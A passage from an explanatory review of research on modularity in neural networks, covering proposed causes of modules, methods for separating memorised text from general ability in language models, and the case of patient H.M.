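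If researchers list the top 10 neurons for each task, the model looks perfectly modular because the lists have nothing in common. If they list the top 500, the lists share 490 of their 510 distinct neurons, an overlap of 96%, and the model looks like a single system. Han and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they lengthened their lists. Scores for whole blocks of weights, like those Bhandari and colleagues used, could miss a group as small as 10 neurons.

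The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. In Han and colleagues' study, unrelated tasks shared few of their top neurons but far more than chance would produce, so it would be correct either to call the tasks largely separate or to stress how much they share.

A model that can't do one of the tasks can bias the result for or against modularity, because the list for that task will be mostly noise. That list will overlap little with the list for an unrelated task, which looks like separation, but also little with the lists for related tasks, which looks like the absence of a module.

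Poor performance is not a good explanation for every negative result. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, and few of them passed the shuffling test. The versions trained with dropout were no more accurate, yet nearly all of them passed.

### One design for all the tests

Researchers would need to run every test on the same models and tasks to settle the question. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) does part of this in small networks. It reports subnetworks that did better on their own tasks than on others. This held across several task families, in more than one network design, and when the researchers selected individual weights. How well a subnetwork did on other tasks varied between families, so the subnetworks also contained shared parts.

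A full comparison would use several language models of different sizes, and several training runs of the smaller ones. The researchers would choose the tasks and cut-offs in advance and leave out any task that a model can't do reliably. They would then apply each method to half of the examples to find candidates for the parts responsible for each task. Depending on the method, these would be clusters of connected neurons, selective neurons, neurons with high attribution scores or fitted subspaces.

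The researchers would test every proposed part on the other half of the examples with the same ablation: they would replace the part's activity and measure the loss on every task. They would also run a test that keeps only that part's activity intact, because a function with a backup elsewhere may survive the removal of one copy. To keep the comparison fair, they would compare a 20-dimensional subspace with a group of 20 neurons, and they would report results for a range of sizes.

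Each method needs its own controls. For clustering, selectivity and fitted subspaces, untrained networks and shuffled copies of trained ones would show how much structure each method finds in a network with no ability. These networks can't serve as controls for ablation because they have no performance to lose. Ablation should instead be compared with removing random parts of the same size from the same layers, and with removing the parts that each method proposes after researchers shuffle the task labels. It would also help to test the methods on two networks whose modules are known in advance. One would consist of two separately trained networks placed side by side, in which every method should find two modules. The other would do a single task worded in two different ways, and no method should find two modules in it.

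If the neurons with high attribution scores gave double dissociations well beyond the controls at every size, Han and colleagues would be right about these models. If only the fitted subspaces did, the models would be modular in the sense that Saha and colleagues propose, but that would be little help to someone hoping to monitor a few neurons. If the neurons separated the tasks at 0.1% of the network but not at 5%, the two sides would agree on the facts and would only have to decide how much of what a task depends on must be separate to count as a module.

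## Why modules form during training

The reason a network becomes modular affects how much we can learn by comparing it with a brain. If the same pressure produces modules in brains and language models, the resemblance is evidence of convergence, like echolocation in bats and whales. But if brains have modules because nerve fibres take up space and energy, and models have them for an unrelated reason, the resemblance may be superficial.

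Researchers have proposed several causes of modularity: changing goals, the cost of connections, a shortage of neurons, the structure of the inputs, and interference between tasks. More than one could contribute. Most of the experiments use very small networks, so applying their results to language models takes some guesswork.

### Goals that change but share parts

In 2005 Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of networks by making random changes to a population and keeping the networks that performed best. When the goal stayed fixed, the evolved networks were usually non-modular. Even a network that started out modular soon gained connections between its modules, because so many such connections are possible that random changes nearly always produce one that improves performance.

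When the goal instead kept switching between problems made of the same parts, the networks evolved a module for each shared part and adapted to each switch by rewiring the connections between modules. For example, a network might receive eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Its goal might switch between detecting whether there is an object on the left *and* one on the right, and detecting whether there is an object on the left *or* the right. Both goals require checking each side for an object, and only the last step differs.

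Evidence from nature gives this some support. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* found that bacterial species from changeable environments tend to have more modular networks of chemical reactions. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect in simulations appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some kinds of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change by recombining the same parts.

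A language model is always trained to predict the next token, but the texts it trains on vary. A mathematical proof and a love letter, for example, need much the same grammar combined with different reasoning. This is a little like training on a set of goals with shared parts, except that a model usually trains on a mixture of texts throughout, rather than on one goal for a long time before switching to another.

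### The cost of connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that modules can evolve under a fixed goal if connections are costly. They used the eight-pixel problem and kept the goal at "left and right". In 50 runs, selection favoured performance alone. In another 50 it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections, though cost affected selection only a quarter of the time. These are the results after 25,000 generations:

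| | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a neuron that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

Penalising connections also made networks more adaptable. When Clune and colleagues changed the goal to "left or right" for networks with perfect scores, those evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

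In a map of the possible networks, those that perform perfectly have many combinations of connection cost and modularity, so selecting for performance alone does little to favour modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost are modular, however, so also selecting for low connection cost pushes evolution towards them. This added selection also raised modularity, though by less, on a problem that doesn't divide into left and right halves. Some of the modularity therefore comes from lowering connection cost itself and reflects little of how the problem divides.

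Jeff Clune's claim that "without a cost, modules never form", made in the press release *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* on his website, is too strong as a general rule. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved reservoirs, recurrent networks in which training adjusts only the output connections, to forecast chaotic systems. Selecting only for forecast accuracy brought the reservoirs into a narrow band of intermediate modularity, and connection costs then decreased within that band. Here the task seems to have set the degree of modularity without any penalty on connections.

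### The length of connections

*Brain-inspired modular training* gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections expensive. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied it to recurrent networks learning the 20 tasks from the 2019 study at New York University. They arranged 400 neurons in a square grid and minimised

*ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(Σ|w| + A Σ d|w|)*

*ℓ_pred* is the error on the tasks, and *λ* sets how strongly connections are penalised. The first sum adds the sizes of all the weights (and biases). The second covers only connections between hidden neurons, and multiplies each weight's size by the distance *d* it spans. With *A* = 1, a weight of 0.5 over a distance of 0.1 adds 0.55 to the expression in brackets, while the same weight over 0.6 adds 0.8. The method also swaps neurons' positions when this lowers the penalty, because otherwise a network that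 already performs well could get stuck with long connections.

After training, only about 100 of the neurons still mattered, and those with similar functions lay close together. To check whether this clustering could be due to chance, Liu and colleagues counted isolated neurons, those with no immediate neighbour in the same functional group, and compared the count with 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. Networks trained with the distance penalty had significantly fewer isolated neurons than the random arrangements, but networks trained with no penalty, or with a penalty only on weight size, did not. The distance penalty also gave a better balance between accuracy and sparse connections than the weight-size penalty on these tasks, but the two gave similar results on a harder set of 84 tasks.

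Functional groups can form in these networks without a distance penalty, so the penalty explains only where the groups are located. In an ordinary layer, swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so training doesn't place related neurons near each other. This may be why the neurons for different domains are mixed together in Han and colleagues' models but not in the brain, where long connections take more material and energy.

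### Separate wiring without separate work

A wiring cost can produce groups of densely connected neurons, but those groups needn't do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of their experiment with two digits, measured how few cross-connections it takes. They used two modules of 100 neurons and varied *p*, the fraction of the possible connections between them that were present. For this network

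*Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)*

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when nothing connects the modules. They measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Retraining:** pass a module's output through only five neurons, retrain the final connections, and check how accurately they can name each digit.
- **Masking:** find the 5% of the network's weights that are best at recognising one digit, and count how many are in each module.
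- **Correlation:** keep one digit's identity the same, vary the rest of the input, and check how similar a module's activity remains.

Each method gives a value for the module's own digit and one for the other digit. Specialisation is the difference between the two values, divided by their sum, so 1 means complete specialisation and 0 means none.

When measured by retraining and by correlation, specialisation began to rise only when *p* fell below 1% and *Q* was above 0.49. When measured by masking, it began to rise at higher values of *p*, but only slightly until *p* fell below about 11%. With *p* at about 18%, the modules showed little or no specialisation, even though *Q* was 0.35, which seems quite high for a score that can't exceed 0.5.

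This is compatible with the results of Clune and colleagues, whose networks often divided the work at a *Q* of about 0.42, because the two experiments treated connections differently. Clune and colleagues penalised every connection, so selection favoured removing any that weren't useful. Béna and Goodman fixed the number of cross-connections and didn't penalise their use, so there was little pressure on the networks to leave them idle.

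### Many tasks and few neurons

Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks of different sizes on different numbers of tasks, again from the 2019 set, and calculated *Q* from their weights. Networks with 16 or 25 neurons were more modular when they had learned more tasks, but the number of tasks made no clear difference in networks with 64 neurons. Wu and Gu suggest that modules let a small network reuse the same circuits for several tasks.

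The smallest networks also performed worst, so their modularity may partly reflect tasks they hadn't learned. Wu and Gu report no ablations, so it isn't clear whether the groups did different work. A shortage of neurons could also make single neurons less specialised, because superposition packs several features into each one.

Adding connections gradually during training may be another cause of modularity. Wu and Gu started some networks of 84 neurons with no internal connections and added ten at a time until each had 800. These networks ended up more modular than those that had all 800 from the start. Brains also form many of their connections while learning, whereas an ordinary language model has all of its connections from the beginning.

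Brains may also form modules in ways that have no counterpart in training. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a mathematical model called peak selection, in which modules emerge during development without strict genetic instructions.

### The structure of the inputs

The form in which a network receives information matters too. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied tasks whose right answer depends on the context. A shopper might want a ripe banana to eat now but an unripe one for later in the week. Let *r* be 1 for a ripe banana and −1 for an unripe one, and let *c* be 1 for "now" and −1 for "later". The shopper should take the banana when *r* and *c* are equal. No weighted sum of *r* and *c* can express this rule, but two hidden neurons can:

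*n₁ = max(0, r + c)* and *n₂ = max(0, −r − c)*

Neuron *n₁* is active only when the banana is ripe and the shopper wants to eat it now, and *n₂* only when the banana is unripe and the shopper wants to eat it later. The shopper takes the banana if either neuron is active. Each neuron works in only one context, so the network has one module for each context.

The network wouldn't need these neurons if its input already contained a separate signal for each combination, such as "ripe and for now". Johnston and Fusi's results fit this reasoning. When each variable had its own direction in the input, the networks developed separate groups of neurons for different contexts. When the input already mixed the variables in many combinations, the networks developed either separate subspaces or no clear structure, depending on how many tasks they had to learn. Neither result required limits on the networks'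 wiring. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) extends the conclusion to complex behaviour more generally.

Modular networks learned new contexts faster than unstructured networks when those contexts were related to the old ones, but more slowly when they were unrelated.

A need to save energy doesn't always favour modules, even in a brain, because the best arrangement also depends on the inputs. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out when separate neurons are the best way to represent several variables in a simple linear network that saves energy and has no negative activations. With two variables, separate neurons are best if a plot of every combination of values that occurs roughly fills a rectangle. If a corner is empty, because certain extreme values never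 occur together, neurons that mix the variables may be better.

In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) studied the connections that carry input to modules, which they defined as groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. In a recurrent network trained to judge which of two signals was stronger, neurons with similar input weights tended to have similar activity (correlation 0.51). Cutting the output of one module reduced accuracy to nearly zero when the first signal was stronger but had no effect when the second was, and cutting the output of another module did the reverse.

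Tanner and colleagues found a similar relationship in brains, where the thalamus relays most sensory information to the cortex. Parts of the cortex with similar connections from the thalamus tended to have similar activity, with a correlation of 0.50 in mice and 0.26 in people. They suggest that these connections influence where modules develop, although a correlation in adult brains can't show what happened during development.

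This is better evidence about where module boundaries lie than about why networks divide work. Tanner and colleagues found that input weights also shape the groups in random, untrained recurrent networks, so some of this structure exists before training. The two modules in their ablation also supported different answers to one task, whereas the main dispute about language models concerns modules for different tasks.

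### Interference between tasks

Han and colleagues propose that interference could cause modules to form in both brains and language models. Towards the end of a detective novel, a model predicting the next word may have to work out who could have fired a shot, why they might have wanted to, and whether the bullet could have come through the window. If the same activity represented all of this, the different kinds of information could get mixed up. During learning, an adjustment that improves one kind of reasoning may also damage another.

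A network with two neurons can show how this damage happens. Let **h** be the neurons' activity and **w** their output weights, so that the output is **w** · **h**. For a target *t* and an error of ½(*t* − **w** · **h**)², a training step changes the weights by

*Δ***w** *= η(t −* **w** *·* **h***)***h**

where *η* is the step size. A step on task B therefore changes the output on task A by

*η(t_B −* **w** *·* **h***_B)(***h***_A ·* **h***_B)*

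The last factor is zero if the two tasks' activity lies in perpendicular directions. In the examples below, task A starts with the correct output of 2, while task B has an output of 1 and a target of 3. The network then takes one step on task B with *η* = 0.1:

| How the tasks use the neurons | Activity on A | Activity on B | Weights | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) → (1.2, 0.4) | 2 → 2.8 | 1 → 2.0 |
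| Separate neurons | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0.5) → (1, 0.9) | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1.8 |
| Same neurons, perpendicular directions | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1.5, 0.5) → (1.7, 0.3) | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1.4 |

In the top row, learning task B worsens the answer to task A. If A's output had started too low, the same step would have improved it, so overlap can help related tasks. This could be why tasks from the same domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains.

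The bottom row is a problem for Han and colleagues' explanation, because perpendicular directions prevent the damage even though both tasks use both neurons. If activations can't be negative, perpendicular directions require separate neurons, as Driscoll and colleagues argued about their recurrent networks. But the six models Han and colleagues studied use a gated design in which activations can be negative. Interference could explain why these models keep their computations separable, but not why the separation appears in individual neurons.

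Simulated evolution gives the argument some support. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* argues that modules in gene networks let an organism gain new patterns of gene activity without losing old ones, even when its environment isn't constantly changing. Tanner and colleagues also cite earlier work in which modules that evolved because connections were penalised helped networks keep old skills while learning new ones.

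This account does not easily explain the networks from the 2019 study. Interference should be worst when networks learn tasks one after another, yet the networks trained that way had mostly mixed neurons. The method that protected their earlier learning may have removed the need for separate neurons.

Han and colleagues didn't test whether interference causes the modules in their models. And although language models don't need to save energy, developers usually train them with *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. This discourages strong connections that contribute little, regardless of their length.

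### Building in brain-like experts

Researchers can also impose a division of work and see whether it helps. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues gave a model experts that specialise as brain networks do. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it easier to interpret and steer.

A model can evidently have brain-like experts without losing much ability. If dividing the work this way greatly helped reasoning, we might expect performance to rise, unless ordinary models already divide the work on their own and get most of the benefit. The result is encouraging for people who want to monitor or control a model, but it can't explain why modules form without being designed in.

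### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could compare the explanations by training many copies of a small language model on invented texts that require several kinds of reasoning. They would change one condition at a time:

| Proposed cause | Change to the training | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing goals | Long blocks of text that recombine the same skills, instead of an even mixture | More separation |
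| Cost of connections | A penalty on weights, with or without distance | More separation |
| Shortage of neurons | Narrower layers | More separation |
| Structure of inputs | Inputs that already combine the relevant variables | Less separation |
| Interference in learning | Removing the part of each update that would raise another task's error | Less separation |
| Interference in processing | Texts that never require two kinds of reasoning at once | Less separation |

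The researchers would measure separation by ablating groups of neurons and also fitted subspaces, since interference might produce separation only in the subspaces. They would need to train each version from several random starts, and to compare models at the same accuracy because narrow layers and altered updates could slow learning.

The two changes that reduce interference matter most for the comparison with brains. If the models still kept their tasks separate after both changes, Han and colleagues' explanation would be hard to defend. The case for convergence would be much stronger if the separation largely disappeared, because brains also have to combine several kinds of reasoning and learn new things without forgetting old ones.

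## Whether memorised material can be separated from general ability

The material a language model has memorised might occupy a different part of the weights from its general abilities, even if no single passage has its own place. A developer could then delete the part that holds memorised material and stop the model reciting private or copyrighted text, without finding each passage. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, report a partial separation of this kind.

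### Curvature on one example and on many

Their method relies on the *curvature* of the loss, which is the model's error on its training data. A weight direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once, and its curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when someone moves the weights that way. In a trained model, moving a distance *ε* along a direction with curvature *c* raises the loss by about

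*½cε²*

A step of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

Earlier studies found high curvature for single memorised examples, because a small change to the weights can break an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues argue that the relationship reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples, so that directions in weight space that store memorised material are flatter than those that support general abilities. For example, a direction that supports grammar might have a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 examples, for an average of 1. A direction that stores one passage might have a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the other 999 examples, for an average of only 0.1.

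This works only if memorised examples don't share directions. If 20 of the 1,000 examples were copies of the same passage, the passage's direction would average 2 and rank above grammar. The same would happen if 20 different passages all relied on the same direction.

Exact curvature is too expensive to calculate for a large model. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, and a full record of its curvature would need a trillion numbers. *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) estimates it from two much smaller matrices:

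*F ≈ G ⊗ A*, where *A* is the average of *aaᵀ* and *G* is the average of *ggᵀ*

Here *a* is the input to the weight matrix, *g* is the gradient of the loss at its output, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of *G* by every entry of *A*. *A* shows which input directions are usually strong, and *G* shows which output directions affect the loss most. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction is one component of the weight matrix, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two directions' strengths.

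If the input directions have strengths 3 and 1 and the output directions have strengths 2 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1. To retain at least 60% of the total curvature of 12, we would keep the components with curvatures 6 and 3 and delete the other two.

### Deleting the low-curvature components

Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on about 20 million tokens of training text for OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. They then edited two of the weight matrices in each of three late MLP layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. They tested the edited model on passages from which the original model could reproduce 48 tokens when given the previous 64, and on historical quotations for which it could supply the last 8 tokens.

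They compared the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet, a supervised method, uses a list of known memorised passages to learn which weights to delete. Pruning by *singular value decomposition* (SVD) needs no data, because it deletes the components that contribute least to the weight matrix.

| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
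|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on passages like those in the first column, and its effect carried over poorly to quotations. The curvature edit doesn't need a list of passages to forget, although the researchers used some known ones to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. Its success on quotations is the best evidence that many memorised texts depend on the same kind of component. The edit also raised perplexity by 20%, so the model got worse at predicting ordinary text.

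Editing an image model caused less collateral damage. The researchers trained an image transformer on photographs, 10% of which had random labels, then edited its first and last MLP layers. Its recall of the wrong labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of those photographs, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. General damage to the network could have reduced its recall of the wrong labels, but wouldn't have improved its accuracy.

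### What else the edit removed

If the deleted components contained only memorised text, the language model should have kept its other abilities. It kept some much better than others:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% → 72.0% |
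| Facts from memory | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% → 59.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% → 3.4% |

In one word problem, the edited model used the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The figures for logic come from selected tests, and scores fell further on some other reasoning tests. For example, the model's score for counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. Counting also needs exact numbers, so this drop fits the pattern of arithmetic errors.

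Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by at most a few percentage points on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the chief executives of companies. The researchers ordered the kinds of fact only roughly by frequency, using results from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. Still, the averaging argument predicts this pattern, since few examples use the weights behind a rare fact.

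Curvature therefore seems to measure how widely a model uses a component, and memorised text is not the only thing that depends on rarely used components. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, describes the flat directions as containing memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns". It also says that the edit can be heavy-handed.

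BalancedSubnet did less harm to facts and arithmetic, scoring 77.9% on PopQA and 61.0% on GSM8K, so arithmetic and recitation evidently don't have to disappear together. But it left most of the quotations intact, and the model often produced nonsense in place of a memorised passage.

### Memory or fragile behaviour

SVD pruning did nearly as well as the curvature edit on OLMo-2 7B. This weakens the case that curvature identifies something special about memory, since SVD uses only the weights. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may pick out similar directions. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, which recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD pruning. The curvature edit also did better on images, where SVD recovered 58.9% of the true labels.

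Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt, because a single wrong token spoils the match. If the edited model had a 6.8% chance of leaving the text at each token, it would complete only 3.4% of the 48-token passages (0.932⁴⁸). If it never returned to the text, about 72% of its output would be wrong on average, close to the 70% that Merullo and colleagues measured. A fairly low error rate per token could therefore explain the fall from 99.9% to 3.4%. A low error rate explains the quotation results less well, because the model would need to make errors on about 20% of tokens for exact recitation of only 8 tokens to fall to 16.1%.

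Before the edit, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input directions in one late layer 23% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the most sharply curved tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did. Both kinds of text used both sets of directions, only to different degrees. Merullo and colleagues think memorisation is probably "highly distributed". They don't claim that the edit removes memories completely, and they expect some to return after further training.

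### Exact curvature in small networks

The separation could depend on K-FAC's approximation, so Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, 2026) calculated the exact curvature of each layer in a small image classifier. They trained the network on ordinary photographs and made it memorise 500 randomly labelled images of random noise. When they kept only about 45 high-curvature directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs with nearly full accuracy but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated the two.

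Bernstein and colleagues also gave wrong labels to 10% of the photographs in another training set. In one late layer, the separation was clear when they measured curvature on correctly labelled photographs but weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. When they edited all the layers together, the separation almost disappeared if the mislabelled photographs were included. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method without knowing which examples a model has memorised. It may matter less in a language model if memorised passages make up only a small part of the text used to measure curvature.

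The separation also appeared in small transformers that had to work out a hidden rule from examples in the prompt. During training, these models first learned to infer new rules, then memorised the rules in their training set and got worse at inferring new ones. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of one MLP layer restored about half of that lost ability. The same edit to the attention part of that block only made performance worse.

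### Removing attention heads

Recitation also depends on attention. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained an on-off switch for every attention head, with the aim of turning off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They then counted how many memorised passages the model could still continue correctly for 32 tokens:

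| Model and heads removed | Heads left | Passages recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, none | 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, chosen heads | 471 | 473 | 9.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, random heads | 471 | 330 | 146.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B, none | 1,024 | 20,000 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B, chosen heads | 650 | 3,500 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, random heads | 650 | 4,751 | 17.2 |

Removing random heads stopped about as much recitation as removing the chosen ones, so a fall in recitation is poor evidence that the removed heads had stored the text. Removing the chosen heads did not harm the prediction of Wikipedia text, and perplexity even improved, but the researchers had selected those heads using other Wikipedia text. The improvement suggests that the selection partly adapted the models to Wikipedia, and other abilities may have suffered.

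Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also chose heads using a different test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. This gave a different set of heads, and removing them also reduced recitation, from 5,540 passages to 1,133 in GPT-2 XL. The researchers conclude that memorisation is spread over many heads. Another possibility is that recitation needs many heads to work together, wherever the text is stored. In GPT-2 XL, removing the heads chosen on Wikipedia roughly halved the gap between the scores of the two likeliest next tokens on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86, while the gap on other text fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. The model therefore predicted the memorised continuation with much less confidence, but this doesn't show where the continuation is stored.

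### How training writes and erases passages

If memorised passages had their own weights, training on other text should not affect the model's memory of them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this is true in the Pythia models. It calls memorised passages *recited* if they occur more than five times in the training data and *recollected* if they occur five times or fewer.

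They divided the effect of each training update on a passage into three factors:

*change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)*

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage responds to changes in the weights. Alignment runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the update moves the weights in a direction that improves the prediction of the passage, negative if the direction worsens it, and zero if the update is perpendicular to the gradient of the loss on the passage.

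In the model with 1 billion parameters, an update from a passage had an alignment with that passage of 0.3 to 0.4 if the passage was recited, about 0.25 if it was recollected, and 0.18 if the model hadn't memorised it. Updates from other text worked against the recited passages for most of training, but had almost no effect on the recollected ones. Recited passages therefore seem to need repetition because other training keeps erasing them.

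The recollected passages fit the idea of private directions well. The recited ones don't, because training on other text keeps erasing them, which would be unlikely if that text used none of the same weights. Models are also most likely to memorise passages that occur many times, so the passages developers most need to separate may be the hardest to separate cleanly.

By step 10,000, less than a tenth of the way through training, the model already correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. Its score on a grammar test first levelled off at about the same time. Memorisation and basic language ability therefore developed together, which gave them plenty of opportunity to share weights.

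Eichin and colleagues nevertheless stopped all recitation in their sample by setting about 20,000 of the model's billion or so weights to zero, which raised the loss on other passages by less than 0.1. This may not be evidence of a compact memory store, because they chose the weights using the same 64 memorised passages on which they tested the result. They also checked for damage only on a small set of other passages, and didn't test whether arithmetic or factual knowledge survived.

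In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head in the lower layers was enough to disrupt recall of memorised passages. One head can hardly store every passage, so it more likely helps the model recognise them, like the head that Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo. Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation was spread across the model, with the largest contributions in the lower layers.

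### Training a model to keep them apart

Developers might separate memorised material from general ability better if they prepare for it during training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested how well ordinary training separates the two. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories seen once and 100 stories repeated 128 times. Other models saw stories with repeated strings of random tokens attached. Removing the memorised random strings did little harm to a model's language, but removing the memorised stories did more. This seems to be because a model can memorise a natural story partly with features it already uses for language. Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network, training favours this shared solution over a separate one.

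Letting repeated stories change only a set of memory neurons, and all other text change only a set of general neurons, failed to separate memorised material from general ability. The general neurons learned less, because repeated stories also teach grammar and vocabulary. Removing the memory neurons then harmed the model's predictions on new stories, and the harm grew as training went on. The two sets had worked together throughout training and had come to depend on each other.

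*Memorisation sinks* avoid the strict division by adapting Maini and colleagues' example-tied dropout to language models. In the small models, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer were active for every text. The other 30% formed a pool, and each text activated its own fixed 30% of that pool. Training on other texts keeps overwriting what the shared neurons learn about a particular passage, but the passage's pool neurons are active less often, so they retain more of it. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

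The small models then predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, while their loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with a few repeated stories. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. These models predicted new stories about as well as models trained without the repetitions, or better.

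This shows that a language model can learn from repeated text without keeping all of the memorised detail in its shared weights, though the separation remains incomplete even when the design encourages it. The method requires every copy of a text to carry the same label. It still worked when 10% of the labels were wrong, but much less well when half were. The researchers didn't test whether someone could still extract the passages with cleverly altered prompts.

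### What would show a true memory component

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, borrow four criteria from neuroscience for deciding whether part of a network is a memory trace: specificity, reactivation, necessity and sufficiency. They also give a formula for extracting such a part from a weight matrix *W*:

*W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†*

*Σ⁺* describes the input activity for the target examples, *Σ⁻* describes it for all other examples, and † marks a kind of matrix inverse. If an input direction has a strength of 9 on the target examples and 1 on the others, the formula assigns nine-tenths of its weight to the target. In an image classifier, subtracting the part for one category, such as cats, removed the ability to recognise that category and left recognition of the others largely intact.

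Recognising cats is a general ability, however, and the formula returns an answer for any set of examples. The criteria are more useful here than the formula. To apply them to memorised text, researchers could use pairs of models like those of Huang and colleagues, in which only one model has seen the passages. They would look for the component using half of the passages and test it on the rest:

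- **Specificity:** The component should respond more to memorised passages than to other text that is equally easy to predict.
- **Reactivation:** The opening of a passage should bring back the activity that the component produces when the model recites it.
- **Necessity:** Removing the component should stop recitation, even with altered openings and after some further training on other text.
- **Sufficiency:** Adding the component to the model that never saw the passages should enable it to recite them.

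The studies of recitation have mostly tested whether a model needs a particular component to recite, and none of them moved a memory component into a model that lacked it. A removal test also needs a control that deletes random components until perplexity rises by the same amount. The model should recite more after the random deletions than after losing the proposed memory component. Otherwise, the result may show only that recitation is fragile.

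Arithmetic needs its own test, because a model that loses it may have memorised the answers to common sums, or may have calculated them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Researchers could count how often each sum occurs in OLMo's public training data. If the edited model failed mainly on sums it had seen many times, the deleted components probably held memorised answers. If it failed just as often on sums that never occur in the data, the edit must have damaged the machinery for calculating.

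## How memory is divided and stored in the brain

An operation in 1953 showed that a person can lose nearly all ability to form new memories and still keep their general intelligence. The patient was Henry Molaison, known as H.M. until his death in 2008. He had had seizures since he was ten, and drugs no longer controlled them, so the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes. The tissue included the amygdala, which is important for fear, and much of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe.

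The seizures eased, but H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. Squire and Wixted (2011), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.*, report that he forgot both words and images, whichever sense they came through. He had no general intellectual loss or disorder of perception.

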